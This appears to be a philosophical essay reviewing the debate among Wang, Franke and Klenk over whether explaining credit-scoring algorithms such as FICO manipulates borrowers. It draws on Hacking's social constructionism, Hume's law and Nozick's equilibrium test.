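# Ulrik Franke and Hao Wang on whether algorithmic transparency manipulates people

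## Wang's argument that explaining an algorithm can manipulate people

Algorithmic transparency means disclosing what data an algorithm uses and how it reaches its decisions. Lenders, employers and courts consult algorithms when they decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, and the people they decide about often don't know what counted against them. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* describes how European data protection law lets people demand an account of the "logic" behind automated decisions about them, so that they can scrutinise and challenge it. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), such rules are based on the premise that systems do less harm when people can understand them. The same article distinguishes disclosure to regulators, who get access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from disclosure to the people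 the system evaluates. The dispute that follows is almost entirely about the second kind.

Hao Wang, a philosopher who took a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam and now works at Wageningen University & Research, opened the debate in July 2022 with *Transparency as Manipulation?*, which argues that disclosing how an algorithm works can itself be a way of manipulating people. Ulrik Franke, of RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, replied later that year, granting much of Wang's argument and asking how much anyone should care. Wang answered in March 2023 with *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* Michael Klenk, a philosopher at TU Delft, joined later that year with *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, which accepts Wang's conclusion but rejects the account of manipulation behind it. Franke answered Klenk in 2024, using Isaiah Berlin's two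 concepts of liberty, and Klenk replied the same year. All six papers appeared in *Philosophy & Technology*.

### Two accounts of transparency

Wang observes that most writing on the subject treats transparency as a question of how much a company should reveal about how its algorithm works. Wang calls this the informational account and contrasts it with a power account, on which disclosure also expresses the interests of those who run the algorithm and their view of the people subject to it, and shapes how those people behave. A lender that announces "we count late payments" tells borrowers something about its method and also what sort of customer it wants.

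In the 2023 reply, Wang recommends both disclosing how algorithms work and watching for the power relations around the disclosure. Wang repeats a passage from the original paper that calls the two approaches "complementary", each useful for different issues.

Wang's concept of power comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. As *Disruptive Behavior in the Postdisciplinary Society* retells Foucault's history, European states began in the seventeenth century to rely less on brute force, which was too expensive for managing large populations, and more on training people to meet a standard. Foucault called this disciplinary power. His best-known illustration is the panopticon, a prison whose inmates feel that someone may be watching at any moment. Under such conditions, as *Treatment adherence redefined* puts it, people take part in their own regulation, so nobody has to force them.

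### The argument on the FICO score

Wang's running example is the FICO score, a three-digit number, generally between 300 and 850, that estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. FICO (2026), the company that invented the score, says 90% of the top US lenders use it. The company calculates the score from a person's credit reports and publishes five factors with their approximate weights. Its consumer guide also contains a good deal of advice, which the table shows beside the factors.

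| Factor | Weight | What counts | Matching advice to borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Late and missed payments, bankruptcies, debts in collection | Pay bills on time |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances, and the share of available credit in use | Keep balances low |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the oldest and newest accounts, and the average age | Don't close unused cards to raise a score |
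| Credit mix | 10% | Cards, instalment loans, mortgages and other types | Have credit and manage it responsibly |
| New credit | 10% | Recently opened accounts and recent applications | Compare loan offers within a short period |

FICO gives the same five weights on its consumer page, and adds that each score comes with a ranked list of the factors that most affected it. On the informational account, this system is fairly transparent, though not fully open. FICO warns that the importance of any factor depends on the rest of the credit report, so nobody can work out a score from the weights alone. Citron and Pasquale, in *The Scored Society*, list opacity first among the problems of credit scoring. This partial opacity doesn't undermine Wang's argument, which requires only that borrowers know enough to see what kind of borrower scores well.

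FICO reports that people with high scores tend to pay on time, keep card balances low, apply for new credit only when they need it and build up a long credit history. Later, it recommends much the same habits, calling them "healthy, responsible credit habits". This turns a statistical description of high scorers into an ideal of the good borrower, and Wang thinks that publishing this ideal disciplines consumers to live up to it.

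The details of this picture of the good borrower give Wang some support. FICO rates a person with no credit cards as a higher risk than one who has managed cards responsibly, and savings don't affect the score. Nor does the interest rate a borrower pays, so paying a ruinous rate on time counts as much as paying a low one. This makes the good borrower look rather like a good customer. But the same guide suggests that newcomers charge small amounts and pay off the balance each month, which may spare them any interest. A lender trying to train profitable customers would be unlikely to offer that advice.

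Wang also worries about how explanations are presented. In its guide, FICO supports its claims with its own research and says that scores help lenders "objectively evaluate" risk. It also says that scores are not unfair to minorities, because the calculation leaves out race and independent research has found no unfairness. Wang worries that people who hear this "scientific and objective narrative" stop looking for other narratives. Marketplace's *credit scores and the bias behind them* (2022), for example, cites average FICO scores of 734 for white Americans and 677 for Black Americans, and points out that accurate historical data can still produce a biased algorithm. Both accounts could be true, since a score might predict repayment well and still carry old disadvantages into the next lending decision. A borrower who has heard only that the score is objective has little reason to ask whether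 it does this. Kiviat (2019), writing on how credit scoring developed, finds that it won widespread legitimacy only after generations of work had standardised and computerised personal information and made it look objective.

Wang calls the result norm objectification. People come to regard the standards behind the score as "natural and necessary" and stop questioning them, and they no longer think of other ways to judge a borrower. Wang also describes ordinary incentives, noting that rational consumers will try to improve their position, but norm objectification goes further. Someone who pays on time because a low score is expensive knows her reason and may still think the whole system unjust, while someone who has objectified the norm no longer considers that possibility. Both pay on time, so they can't be distinguished by their payment records.

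Lenders benefit, and Wang calls the algorithm "a commercial tool for lenders to make profits". In Klenk's reconstruction, lenders can charge disciplined borrowers higher interest at a lower risk of default. The claim about higher interest is doubtful. In FICO's own illustration, lenders keep their lowest rates for scores above 730 or 760, so a borrower who conforms should pay less for each dollar borrowed, and the lenders' gain would have to come from fewer defaults and perhaps from more borrowing. But according to Kiviat, pricing loans by risk helped financial firms put profit ahead of repayment, which suggests that they could also make money from people who fall short of the norm.

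Wang borrows a definition of manipulation from Daniel Susser and colleagues, for whom manipulators exploit their targets' weaknesses and vulnerabilities to steer the targets' decisions towards the manipulators' own ends. Klenk calls this the vulnerability view. Applying it to credit scoring, Wang argues that lenders, who hold far more power than borrowers, exploit the borrowers' readiness to accept norms for the lenders' own profit. This charge would stand even if everything FICO publishes were accurate.

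In the 2023 reply, Wang broadened the charge. Wang says credit scoring was a case study, chosen to show how unequal power in general can work through transparency, and that manipulation need not involve norms or penalties. On this account, companies can also manipulate people by rearranging the options in front of them, or by publishing explanations of their algorithms to soothe the public and regulators and so escape stricter rules. Klenk objects that it is unclear how transparency could manipulate people except through norm objectification. That seems right about rearranging options, which has no evident connection with disclosure, but soothing the public with explanations is a fairly clear example of transparency manipulating people by other means.

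### Whether disclosure changes what people do

Klenk says little about norm objectification itself, but remarks that several empirical questions about it are open, including whether it is intended or a side effect. Bauer and Gill's experiment in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2023) comes closest to testing it. They studied how people react when they learn that an algorithm has scored them.

They recruited 566 people online to play the borrower in a one-shot investment game. An investor has 10 units of money, worth ten cents each, and either keeps them all or hands them all over. If handed over, the money triples to 30 units, and the borrower can return any amount, including nothing, without penalty. In the main condition, borrowers learned that a machine-learning model had used their answers to a questionnaire to predict whether they would return more than 10 units, and that the investor knew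 the prediction. Before learning their own prediction, they had to choose a repayment for each of the two possible predictions, so Bauer and Gill could observe reactions to predictions that people had not received. A baseline group was not told about any prediction. In three further groups, the investor had not seen the prediction, the prediction came from human experts, or both.

Borrowers in the baseline returned 12.15 units on average. When the investor had seen the prediction, the average rose to 13.45 if it was favourable and fell to 9.13, less than the investor had put in, if it was unfavourable. When the investor had not seen it, the averages were 13.22 and 10.45, so knowing one's score had an effect on its own. The change came from borrowers whose behaviour had been predicted wrongly, while correct predictions made no significant difference. Borrowers who generally tended to return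 favours, as measured by a separate survey question, returned 9.49 units instead of 13.73 when they were predicted to repay little. Those without that tendency returned 12.46 instead of 9.41 when the prediction was favourable.

Bauer and Gill attribute the shift to what borrowers thought the investor expected of them. Borrowers guessed that the investor expected 12.56 units in the baseline, but 5.79 after an unfavourable prediction that the investor had seen and disregarded. They seem to have used the score as a starting point for judging what was acceptable, and an investor who went ahead despite a bad score gave them an excuse to keep more. Bauer and Gill consider the evidence for these mechanisms suggestive and don't rule out others.

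The experiment gives Wang some support because it shows that disclosure can change behaviour, but it doesn't test norm objectification. The game had no future lenders or penalties, so those incentives, which complicate evidence from real credit, can't explain why people moved towards what they thought others expected. However, the borrowers learned only their score and how it was used, not which answers had produced it or what a good borrower does. The session also lasted about ten minutes, hardly long enough for a standard to come to seem natural. Wang expects disclosure to draw borrowers towards a standard that profits lenders, whereas people with an unfavourable score moved closer to what it predicted, at the investor's expense. Bauer and Gill suggest that a real borrower who got a loan despite a low score might pay late after learning of the score.

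Firms' conduct is another reason for caution. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Qiaochu Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) report that most firms keep their algorithms opaque, saying that users might otherwise game them. If disclosure reliably turned users into the customers a firm wants, firms would probably be keener on it. Credit scoring may be an exception, because people would game a payment history mainly by paying their bills, which is what lenders want.

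### Whether the change is manipulation

Klenk argues that even if borrowers come to take the scoring norms for granted, disclosure would not be manipulative on the vulnerability view, because following norms is not a weakness. People are social animals who regularly treat norms as objective, a disposition that is probably an evolutionary adaptation and often useful. If it counts as a vulnerability, friendliness to others would seem to count as one too. Wang might say that it becomes a vulnerability only where one side has much more power. Klenk replies that the harms of an unexamined norm, such as believing falsehoods or misreading one's own reasons, also arise among equals, so Wang's emphasis on power remains unexplained.

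I would not, on this ground alone, give up the idea that norm-following can be exploited.

Trust is natural and useful too, but swindlers exploit it. Klenk is right, though, that Wang never defines a vulnerability, so Wang still needs to explain when ordinary norm-following leaves people exposed.

Klenk next objects that any unfairness lies in the scoring system, not in the explanation of it. Borrowers who learn, correctly, that late payment lowers their score pay on time and do better. If the system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone explained it, and Wang set out to show that the explaining is manipulative. A defender of Wang could answer that the explanation keeps borrowers stuck in an unfair system, because those who believe the score is neutral will not fight it. Klenk sees no harm in this, since it leaves borrowers where they already were and only deprives them of a possible improvement.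 That is hard to accept, because talking a prisoner out of trying an unlocked door harms him even though it leaves him where he was.

Klenk's factual objection is stronger. Unfair systems can presumably survive without transparency, and Klenk knows of no evidence that keeping borrowers ignorant would bring reform any sooner. Without such evidence, nobody can say that disclosure keeps people in unfair systems longer than secrecy would. In any case, Wang's 2023 recommendation is to make algorithms as transparent as possible, with more attention to power.

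Klenk also doubts that exploiting weakness is what makes influence manipulative. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career unless the employee gives in to improper demands exploits a vulnerability, but this is coercion, and Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. Exploitation is therefore not sufficient for manipulation. On their view it is not necessary either, because they require only that the influence be hidden, and they treat exploiting weaknesses as the means by which hidden influence works. Wang leaves out this requirement and at times seems to reject it, writing that power can manipulate through the transparency of "truth". Klenk has doubts about the requirement too. If manipulation ends as soon as the victim notices it, the remedy may become educating victims when it ought to be restraining manipulators.

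Unless Wang requires manipulation to be hidden, the manager's threat counts as manipulation, but with that requirement Wang has to say what is hidden about a list of factors on a public website. Wang's best answer is probably that the factors are public but the effect of publishing them is hidden. In that case, though, a borrower who has read Wang's paper is no longer being manipulated. Klenk avoids the difficulty by looking at the influencer's motives. On Klenk's "indifference view", manipulation is influence that is meant to be effective but isn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to its target. Franke, writing a year earlier, did not contest the charge of manipulation and asked what a reader who accepts it should think of transparency.

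## Whether the facts about transparency show that it is bad

Franke begins by classifying Wang's power account as constructionist, though Wang never describes it that way. A constructionist about something claims that people take it for granted, although social forces produced it and it need not have existed. Foucault's followers often argue this way, and some of the works on credit that Wang cites are about the "construction" of the consumer. If the label fits, Franke can ask whether Wang's argument gives us a reason to think transparency is bad, as one can ask of any constructionist argument about its subject.

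### Four theses about explaining credit scores

Franke takes the framework from Ian Hacking's *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), a philosopher's attempt to sort out what people mean when they call things as different as gender, danger and quarks social constructions. Hacking uses X for the thing in question and numbers the theses from zero. If X is the practice of explaining credit scores to borrowers, they come out roughly like this:

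- **(0) People take X for granted, and it appears inevitable.** Borrowers assume that an explanation of their score simply passes on neutral information.
- **(1) X need not have existed, or need not be as it is.** Lenders could have kept the scoring secret, or explained who profits from it and what other standards they might have used.
- **(2) X is quite bad as it is.** The explanations train borrowers to suit lenders.
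- **(3) We would be much better off without X, or with a radically different X.** Lenders should stop giving these explanations or give very different ones.

Hacking treats (0) as a precondition because arguing that something is a social construction is pointless if everybody already knows it. That is why nobody writes a book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve. The FICO score seems not to meet this precondition, since it is no secret that a company invented it. But Hacking also distinguishes objects from ideas. Sweden's economy in 2000 was obviously the result of historical events, while the idea of "the economy", which newspapers report as up or down, has come to feel unavoidable. Similarly, few people think the FICO score had to exist, but many may think that everyone has a measurable degree of creditworthiness, and that it consists of paying on time and keeping balances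 low. Wang's norm objectification concerns this second kind of belief.

(1) is easy to support for that idea, since a single number is evidently not the only way to judge a borrower. Kiviat found that consumer scoring took generations of groundwork. Lenders to American businesses relied instead on narrative reports, partly because creditors had no institutions for sharing information and borrowers resisted intrusive surveillance.

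Hacking also describes how an idea of this kind can change the people it covers. Unlike quarks, people can learn how others classify them and adapt, sometimes until the old description is no longer true. He calls this a looping effect. Publishing the factors behind a credit score can easily start one, because borrowers who learn what good borrowers do can try to become good borrowers themselves. But a school that publishes its marking criteria affects its pupils in much the same way, and few people would object to that.

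Franke takes X to be algorithmic transparency, or people's reactions to it, which leaves some room for confusion between transparency and the norms it reveals. Someone can decide that the norms of good credit are bad without deciding that publishing them is bad, and a campaigner against the norms would presumably want them published. In one of Franke's examples, the reader concludes that transparency about the score is bad and should end, but in another, the reader concludes that the scoring algorithm and its documentation need radical change.

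### Hume's law

Franke's main point is that (0) and (1) are claims of fact, while (2) and (3) are evaluations. Hume's law is the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. Even if borrowers take the norms of good credit for granted, and lenders and scoring firms made those norms, it doesn't follow that the norms are bad or that explaining them is. The seven-day week is also a human invention that feels natural, and most people are content with it. Hacking himself says that something may turn out not to have been inevitable without being bad.

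To conclude from the facts that transparency is bad, Wang needs a moral premise, such as "it is wrong for lenders to shape what borrowers want for the lenders' own profit". This premise may well be true, but more history of credit scoring won't establish it. Two readers could agree with every factual statement in Wang's paper and still disagree about this premise, and therefore about whether transparency is bad.

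Hacking observes that most enthusiastic users of the idea of social construction want to criticise, change or destroy what they are writing about. Readers who know this tend to overlook the gap and assume that anyone who states (1) also means (2) and (3).

Wang takes Franke to imply that manipulation is not wrong in itself and that judging it is more a matter of personal choice. Hume's law doesn't imply this. Someone who accepts the law can believe that slavery is wrong everywhere and for everyone, and deny only that facts alone prove it.

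The law doesn't make the facts irrelevant either. If (1) is true, "that's just how lending works" is a poor defence of the FICO score, and a borrower who thought the score fair because she couldn't imagine an alternative loses that reason. Hacking, following the sociologist Karl Mannheim, calls this sort of criticism unmasking. The critic weakens an idea's authority by exposing the function it serves, without refuting the idea. Wang's facts can weaken the "scientific and objective narrative" around credit scores in this way. They remove one argument for leaving things as they are, though there may be better arguments for doing so.

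### Six grades of commitment

Hacking sorts social constructionists into six grades by how strongly they want to change the things they consider socially constructed. Franke uses this scale to show that readers who accept Wang's account of the facts can still take many different attitudes toward transparency.

| Grade | Attitude to X | Applied to explanations of credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | X came out of social events, and may be good or bad | The explanations have a history, which is worth knowing |
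| Ironic | X could have been quite different, but for now we are stuck with it | Another standard was possible, but borrowers have to live by this one |
| Reformist | X is bad, and although we can't yet do without it, we can improve it | Lenders should keep explaining scores and add what they now leave out |
| Unmasking | X has a false authority, which it loses once people see what function it serves | Talk of objectivity protects the lenders' interests |
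| Rebellious | X is not inevitable, it is bad, and we would be better off without it | The present explanations should go |
| Revolutionary | As for the rebel, but with action to change the world | Campaigners should force lenders to abandon them |

Hacking puts the reformist and unmasking grades at the same level of his scale, because a person can be a reformist without being an unmasker, or the reverse. He thinks unmaskers generally accept (2) and probably (3), but unmasking is an intellectual exercise, and an unmasker may do nothing further.

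Franke remarks that Wang sometimes hints at (2) and (3), but leaves open how far Wang endorses them. The evidence points to the middle of the scale. *Transparency as Manipulation?* ends its abstract with the advice not to open an algorithm's black box "without challenging the existing power relations", which is more than a historian or an ironist would ask for. But in a 2023 reply, Wang recommends both transparency and attention to power, and argues for a duty to achieve the two together from the philosopher Ruth Marcus's principle that people ought to act so that they can meet all their obligations at once. Wang is therefore an unmasker and a reformist about transparency, who accepts something like (2) for the disclosures that lenders now make and rejects (3) if it means that they should stop disclosing. Wang may well be a rebel about the unequal power behind the disclosures.

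### Whether the power account is constructionist

Wang rejects Franke's description of the power account on two counts. First, the account is not only Foucauldian, since discipline is just one case of the unequal power that worries Wang. Wang gives the example of Google and Facebook, whose projects to make their algorithms easier to explain may be mere "ethics washing".

This doesn't help with Hume's law. A company may have more power than its users and publish explanations to calm regulators, but these are still facts, and a reader needs a moral premise to condemn them. But the reply shows that Hacking's theses fit only part of Wang's charge. A company can calm a regulator without making anything seem inevitable, and (0) doesn't apply in that case.

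Wang also denies that the account is constructionist. As Wang understands them, constructionists assume that a thing is either objective or a product of power, but not both. Wang thinks that algorithmic transparency is both, and that the informational and power accounts can therefore complement each other.

Hacking's theses contain no such assumption. One of his examples is rent, which exists only because people have created landlords, leases and money. But it is an objective fact that a tenant owes $850 on the first of the month. Hacking takes this distinction, between depending on human practices and being subjective, from the philosopher John Searle. Credit scores also would not exist without lenders and scoring firms, but a borrower with a score of 640 who believes it is 720 is wrong.

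Franke did invite the objection a little by listing, among the factual claims of constructionism, that the FICO system is "not objective". That phrase could mean that the scores are inaccurate or that somebody's interests shaped the system, and only the second is relevant to (1). Hacking is wary of words like "objective" because their meanings have shifted so much over time, and he warns that arguments that rely on them are risky.

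Some constructionists are closer to the ones Wang describes. Hacking reports that in disputes about natural science, they tend to hold that the world doesn't determine how we classify it, while their opponents reply that it has a structure which scientists discover. Franke's argument doesn't depend on that dispute or on the label "constructionist", because Hume's law applies to any factual account of credit scoring, whatever its author calls it.

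### Whether "manipulation" is already a judgement

A more serious reply is Wang's claim that manipulation is "inherently immoral" because it exploits people, whether or not they mind. Wang notes that some accounts of nineteenth-century America portray slaves as joyful and well treated, but argues that even if some did feel happy, slavery was immoral and society had to abolish it.

If Wang is right about the word "manipulation", anyone who grants that disclosure manipulates people has granted that something is wrong with it. "This is manipulation" would be a moral premise, and a moral conclusion could follow from it without breaking Hume's law. Franke can treat (0) and (1) as purely factual only because neither mentions manipulation. But Wang claims more than (0) and (1) in the paper, and both Wang and Klenk read Franke as agreeing that transparency can manipulate people. Franke uses the word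 in the commentary's title and central question without saying whether it is meant as a criticism.

But this has a drawback for Wang. If nothing counts as manipulation unless it is wrong, then showing that FICO's consumer guide leads borrowers to accept norms that profit lenders is not enough to prove that the guide is manipulative. Anyone making that charge must also show that leading borrowers to accept those norms is wrong, which was Franke's question in the first place. That argument is still needed, but now it has to be made before the guide can be called manipulative rather than afterward.

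Few philosophers build wrongness into the definition in this way, according to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The entry compares such definitions to defining murder as wrongful homicide. It quotes Allen Wood, who argues that words like "manipulation" should refer to objective facts that give us reasons to condemn or approve. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, likewise reports that most philosophers expect to explain in non-moral terms what makes wrongful manipulation wrong. A definition can still help explain the word's bad reputation by tying manipulation to some feature that we have separate reasons to dislike.

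Wang's definition seems to be of that kind, with exploitation as the feature. But "exploit" raises the same problem. Hacking discusses the claim that American colleges exploit their scholarship basketball stars, and thinks such a claim is meant less to describe the relation than to change how people see it. If exploiting a disposition only means making use of it, a teacher exploits children's readiness to accept norms when she teaches them to queue, and does nothing wrong. If it means making unfair use of it, Wang has to show separately that lenders are unfair to borrowers. The comparison with slavery can't show this. It persuades us because we already have overwhelming reasons to condemn slavery, and it shows only that borrowers' contentment would not excuse a wrong established on other grounds.

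"Inherently immoral" could also mean several things. The strongest view is that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. Few people hold it, since hardly anyone would say that an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acts wrongly on balance. A weaker view is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. A still weaker view is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which sometimes doesn't apply at all, as with misdirection in sport. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to smooth over awkwardness. But Cohen counts as manipulation a good deal that most people would call tact, and people usually mean the word at least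 partly as a criticism.

The most plausible version of Wang's claim is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent. Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, doesn't claim even that much, and leaves open that manipulative transparency may be permissible all things considered. But if Wang is right, and FICO's explanations do manipulate borrowers, then there is something wrong with the explanations, which (0) and (1) could not show. To reach (2), Wang would still have to weigh that wrong against what borrowers gain from the explanations, such as cheaper loans and some idea of why a lender turned them down.

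Thesis (3) also requires a comparison with the alternatives. Neither Klenk nor Wang favours secrecy, so the relevant alternative is a fuller explanation that tells borrowers what lenders gain from the score and how else lenders might judge people. Nobody in the exchange has tested whether borrowers who read such an explanation would question the norms more than readers of FICO's explanation do.

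## Franke's test: would you still do it if you knew why?

A reader may accept all of Wang's facts and still not know how much to worry about them. To help, Franke borrows a test from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who discusses free will at length in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). According to a Harvard course handout, *Nozick's Philosophical Explanations* (2019), Nozick's main concern there, more than blame or punishment, was our value as agents, which seems to shrink if earlier causes determine everything we do.

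One thing we might still want is that our acts could survive our learning what caused them. Nozick calls an act in equilibrium for a person if:

- (a) the person does it or wants to do it, and
- (b) if the person knew the causes of doing it or wanting to do it, they would still do it, or want to, as much.

Nozick arrived at (b) by tightening an earlier version. The words "as much" make (b) demanding. If a man learns that he wants a certain beer because of an advertisement, and then wants it slightly less, his wish was in disequilibrium even if he still buys the beer. But (b) is hypothetical, so an act can be in equilibrium even if the person has never thought about its causes. Nozick uses a separate word, "socratizes", for an act or belief that stays unchanged once the person actually knows its causes.

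Partial knowledge complicates this test because a person's answer can change as she learns more. Suppose a borrower learns that she wants a credit card because a bank's marketing made cards look grown-up, and she loses interest. Then she learns that her wish also came from her father's sensible advice about building a credit history, and she wants the card again. Nozick therefore adds in a footnote that the person must eventually know enough that learning more wouldn't change her answer. If she would go on changing her mind forever, the act is not in equilibrium.

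### Two uses of a credit card

Franke applies the test to two things a borrower might do after learning how the FICO score works. In each case, the borrower knows what the score rewards and then finds out why.

| | Buying on credit | Paying the bill on time |
|---|---|---|
| The belief behind the act | This purchase won't hurt my credit score | I should pay my bills on time |
| What disclosure taught the borrower | The score doesn't punish some extra debt if payments arrive on time | The score punishes late payment |
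| Why the score works that way | Lenders make their profit from customers who use credit and pay interest | Lenders would go bankrupt if borrowers stopped paying |
| What else may influence the borrower | Paying upfront costs less in total | Responsible credit has real advantages, and lending can't last without incentives to pay on time |
| Likely result | Disequilibrium | Equilibrium |

In the first case, the borrower may decide to use a debit card or cash instead. In a hypothetical example, if she puts a $1,000 purchase on a card that charges 2% a month, buys nothing else with it and repays $40 a month, she needs 35 months and pays about $400 in interest. If she repays about $95 a month, she finishes in a year and pays about $135 in interest. With a debit card, she pays no interest.

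These figures also show a weakness in the example. The interest is a cost of the purchase and doesn't explain why she wants to make it. It would be a reason to pay cash even if a charity had designed the score. If the $400 changes her mind, she was badly informed about prices, which has little to do with Wang's argument. A cleaner test would be to find a borrower who knows the interest and still wants to use the card, and tell her only that lenders profit from people who think as she does. Some borrowers would be annoyed enough not to use the card, while others wouldn't mind, since shops also profit from their customers.

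The example also leaves out credit use, which counts towards the score. A large purchase can therefore lower the score for a while even if the borrower makes every payment on time. A borrower who acted on the opposite belief was simply mistaken.

In the second case, the borrower will probably be as willing to pay as before after learning why late payments lower the score. Franke describes lenders as designing the score, which is not quite right, since FICO designs it and lenders use it. But lenders' needs presumably shape what FICO offers them, so the example still works.

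The two cases differ partly because Franke describes lenders as seeking profit in one and survival in the other. One could instead say that lenders must earn interest to stay solvent, and that they punish lateness because reliable customers are profitable. Both descriptions would be true, and they might make the borrower feel better about buying on credit and worse about paying on time. Nozick's caveat about partial knowledge helps, because a borrower who knew enough would know both descriptions. In practice, whoever explains the causes will have some influence on the result.

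### Why people get different results

Whether a behaviour is in equilibrium always depends on the person. A borrower who pays off her credit card balance every month, and so pays no interest, can learn about lenders' profits and keep using the card. Someone who has spent years paying off old debts may stop using the card at once. Even paying on time could be in disequilibrium for a borrower who thinks consumer lending does more harm than good, since the advantages of credit would not reassure him. Franke quotes Nozick's remark that a position can have good motives as well as bad ones, so discovering a lender's selfish motive doesn't oblige anyone to abandon the behaviour the lender wanted.

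Franke uses this test to explain why readers who agree about the facts can reach different grades on Hacking's scale. If disclosure regularly leads you to do things you would stop doing once you knew why, you will gradually come to think that disclosure is bad and should end, but you will see little wrong with it if you would still do them.

That first conclusion is too quick. The borrower gave up her card because she learned *more* about the score, namely why it allows her to carry debt. She objects that the original explanation left this out. That gives her a reason to want a fuller explanation, but hardly any reason to want secrecy, which would have hidden both the rule and the interests behind it.

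Franke argues that it is individually rational to care to the extent that transparency induces you to do acts that are in disequilibrium. He rightly calls this answer partial and limited, but it's a sensible place to start. A borrower can use it to distinguish influences she would accept from those that work only as long as she doesn't understand them.

### Socrates, Whitehead and the cost of reflection

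Applying the test takes effort, and Franke ends with two opposing views on whether such effort is worthwhile. Socrates held that the unexamined life is not worth living, which suggests that we should look into the causes of what we do. The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead held nearly the opposite, writing in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking. He compared thought to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

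Franke finds both views appealing and doesn't choose between them. Whitehead is plainly right about arithmetic, where nobody should go back to the axioms before adding two numbers. Klenk agrees with Franke that conscious deliberation isn't always valuable, and claims only that it sometimes is.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because (b) asks what a person would do if they knew the causes. Someone whose bank pays her card bill automatically may not think about it for years, and the payments can still be in equilibrium. She then gets the benefit of Whitehead's habit and keeps what Socrates wanted to protect. But she can't be confident of this unless she has at some point asked herself why she pays. It seems reasonable to reserve such reflection for choices that are costly or that settle many later ones, such as whether to carry card debt at all, and not to repeat it for each purchase.

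Nozick's deeper doubt is that as we learn more from psychology and sociology about why we want things, our wants and even our characters may change, and we may then judge the same causes differently. He thought we might be near the beginning of such a development, and nobody knows whether it would ever reach a stable point. So a borrower can at best say that an act is in equilibrium for her as she is now, which is usually enough for a decision such as how to pay for a television.

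### Influence that also shapes the judge

A more troubling case arises when the influence has shaped the values a person uses to judge its causes. Norm objectification would be such an influence, since Wang writes in *Transparency as Manipulation?* that people become "internally motivated" to follow the norms. After years of advice about credit scores, for example, a borrower might believe that being a profitable customer is part of being a responsible adult. If she then learned that lenders had encouraged this belief for profit, she would be unsurprised and would approve. Her borrowing would be in equilibrium, but only because the influence had been so thorough.

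A defender of the test could reply that the causes of her act include the causes of her values, so she needs to know those too. Knowing them helps if she has other values that the lenders did not shape. For example, she may dislike being talked into things and be shocked to learn where her idea of responsibility came from. If she has no such value, more information will not help, because she will judge it by the standards the lenders gave her.

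But the test can't require values that nobody shaped, because no such values exist. Parents who teach a child honesty also give her the standards she later uses to approve of having learned it, and few people would find her honesty suspect for that reason. To distinguish the child's case from the borrower's, we need to know whether the teaching was good for them, or whether it left them able to question it. The equilibrium test doesn't measure either. Disequilibrium is therefore fairly good evidence that something is wrong with an influence, but equilibrium is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong with it.

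Another of Nozick's ideas would catch some of the cases that the test misses. According to Harvard's handout, Nozick says an act tracks rightness if, roughly, the person wouldn't do it if it were forbidden and would do it if it were required. Suppose a lender adds a charge it has no right to. A borrower whose payments track rightness will refuse to pay the charge, while one who has merely absorbed the rule "always pay on time" may pay it without question. But anyone applying this standard must already have a view about which payments are right. Franke's test doesn't require one, which is much of its appeal for readers who disagree about the morality of lending.

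The test also applies only to what people do or want to do. If disclosure keeps a borrower from ever imagining another way to judge creditworthiness, she won't think of joining a campaign for one, and there may be no act of hers to test.

### Wang's political reply

In a 2023 reply, Wang accepts that nobody can reflect on every detail of life. But Wang thinks people should be *able* to reflect when they want to, and that this ability matters both to them and to democracy. Someone may not mind if an algorithm nudges her towards a credit card, but mind very much if one manipulates her political views. Wang concludes that evaluating manipulation is a political matter, and that society has a duty to build algorithmic systems that allow people's capacity to deliberate to develop healthily.

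The comparison with contented slaves, which belongs to this argument, is a good reply to anyone who thinks contentment settles the matter, but Franke's test doesn't measure contentment. A slave who was cheerful because his owner had told him that freed slaves starve might be furious to learn why the owner said so, and his obedience would then be in disequilibrium. The example does damage the test if the slave has come to think his servitude is just and would still think so after hearing the whole story, because he is wronged whatever his answer.

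So Wang shows that equilibrium can't be the only standard for judging a social system, but Franke never said it was. Franke's answer is about how much it is rational for an individual to care, while Wang's is about what a society must do. A careful borrower whose own acts are all in equilibrium may have little to fear from FICO's explanations and still vote to change them for the sake of others.

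The strongest argument in Wang's reply is that the equilibrium test assumes a person who learned the causes of an act could think about them properly. If algorithms weaken that ability, people will pass the test because they no longer object to much, and by Franke's answer they should care less as their situation gets worse. But the evidence for this argument is weak. Wang cites critical studies of how artificial intelligence in general discourages deliberation and critical thinking, and it's hard to believe that reading five factors on a lender's website has any such effect on a citizen's politics.

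Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, also moves away from judging single acts of manipulation. Graff argues that the people behind social media feeds and advertisements may not intend to manipulate anyone, and that critics should look instead at the risk to users' autonomy. Wang's concern with the ability to reflect fits this approach well, since a society could protect that ability without proving that any particular lender meant to exploit anyone.

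Wang describes the duty to combine transparency with attention to power as a collective responsibility, which identifies who should act but gives very little guidance on what they should build.

### What a collective remedy could look like

Specialists could do some of the examining. Eli Talbert, the data scientist who wrote *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* for The Regulatory Review, thinks it is risky to tell people how an algorithm evaluates them when they have strong incentives to get a good result, can work out how to get one, and can do so without improving what the algorithm is supposed to measure. Talbert thinks credit scoring meets all three conditions, because an industry now helps people raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy.

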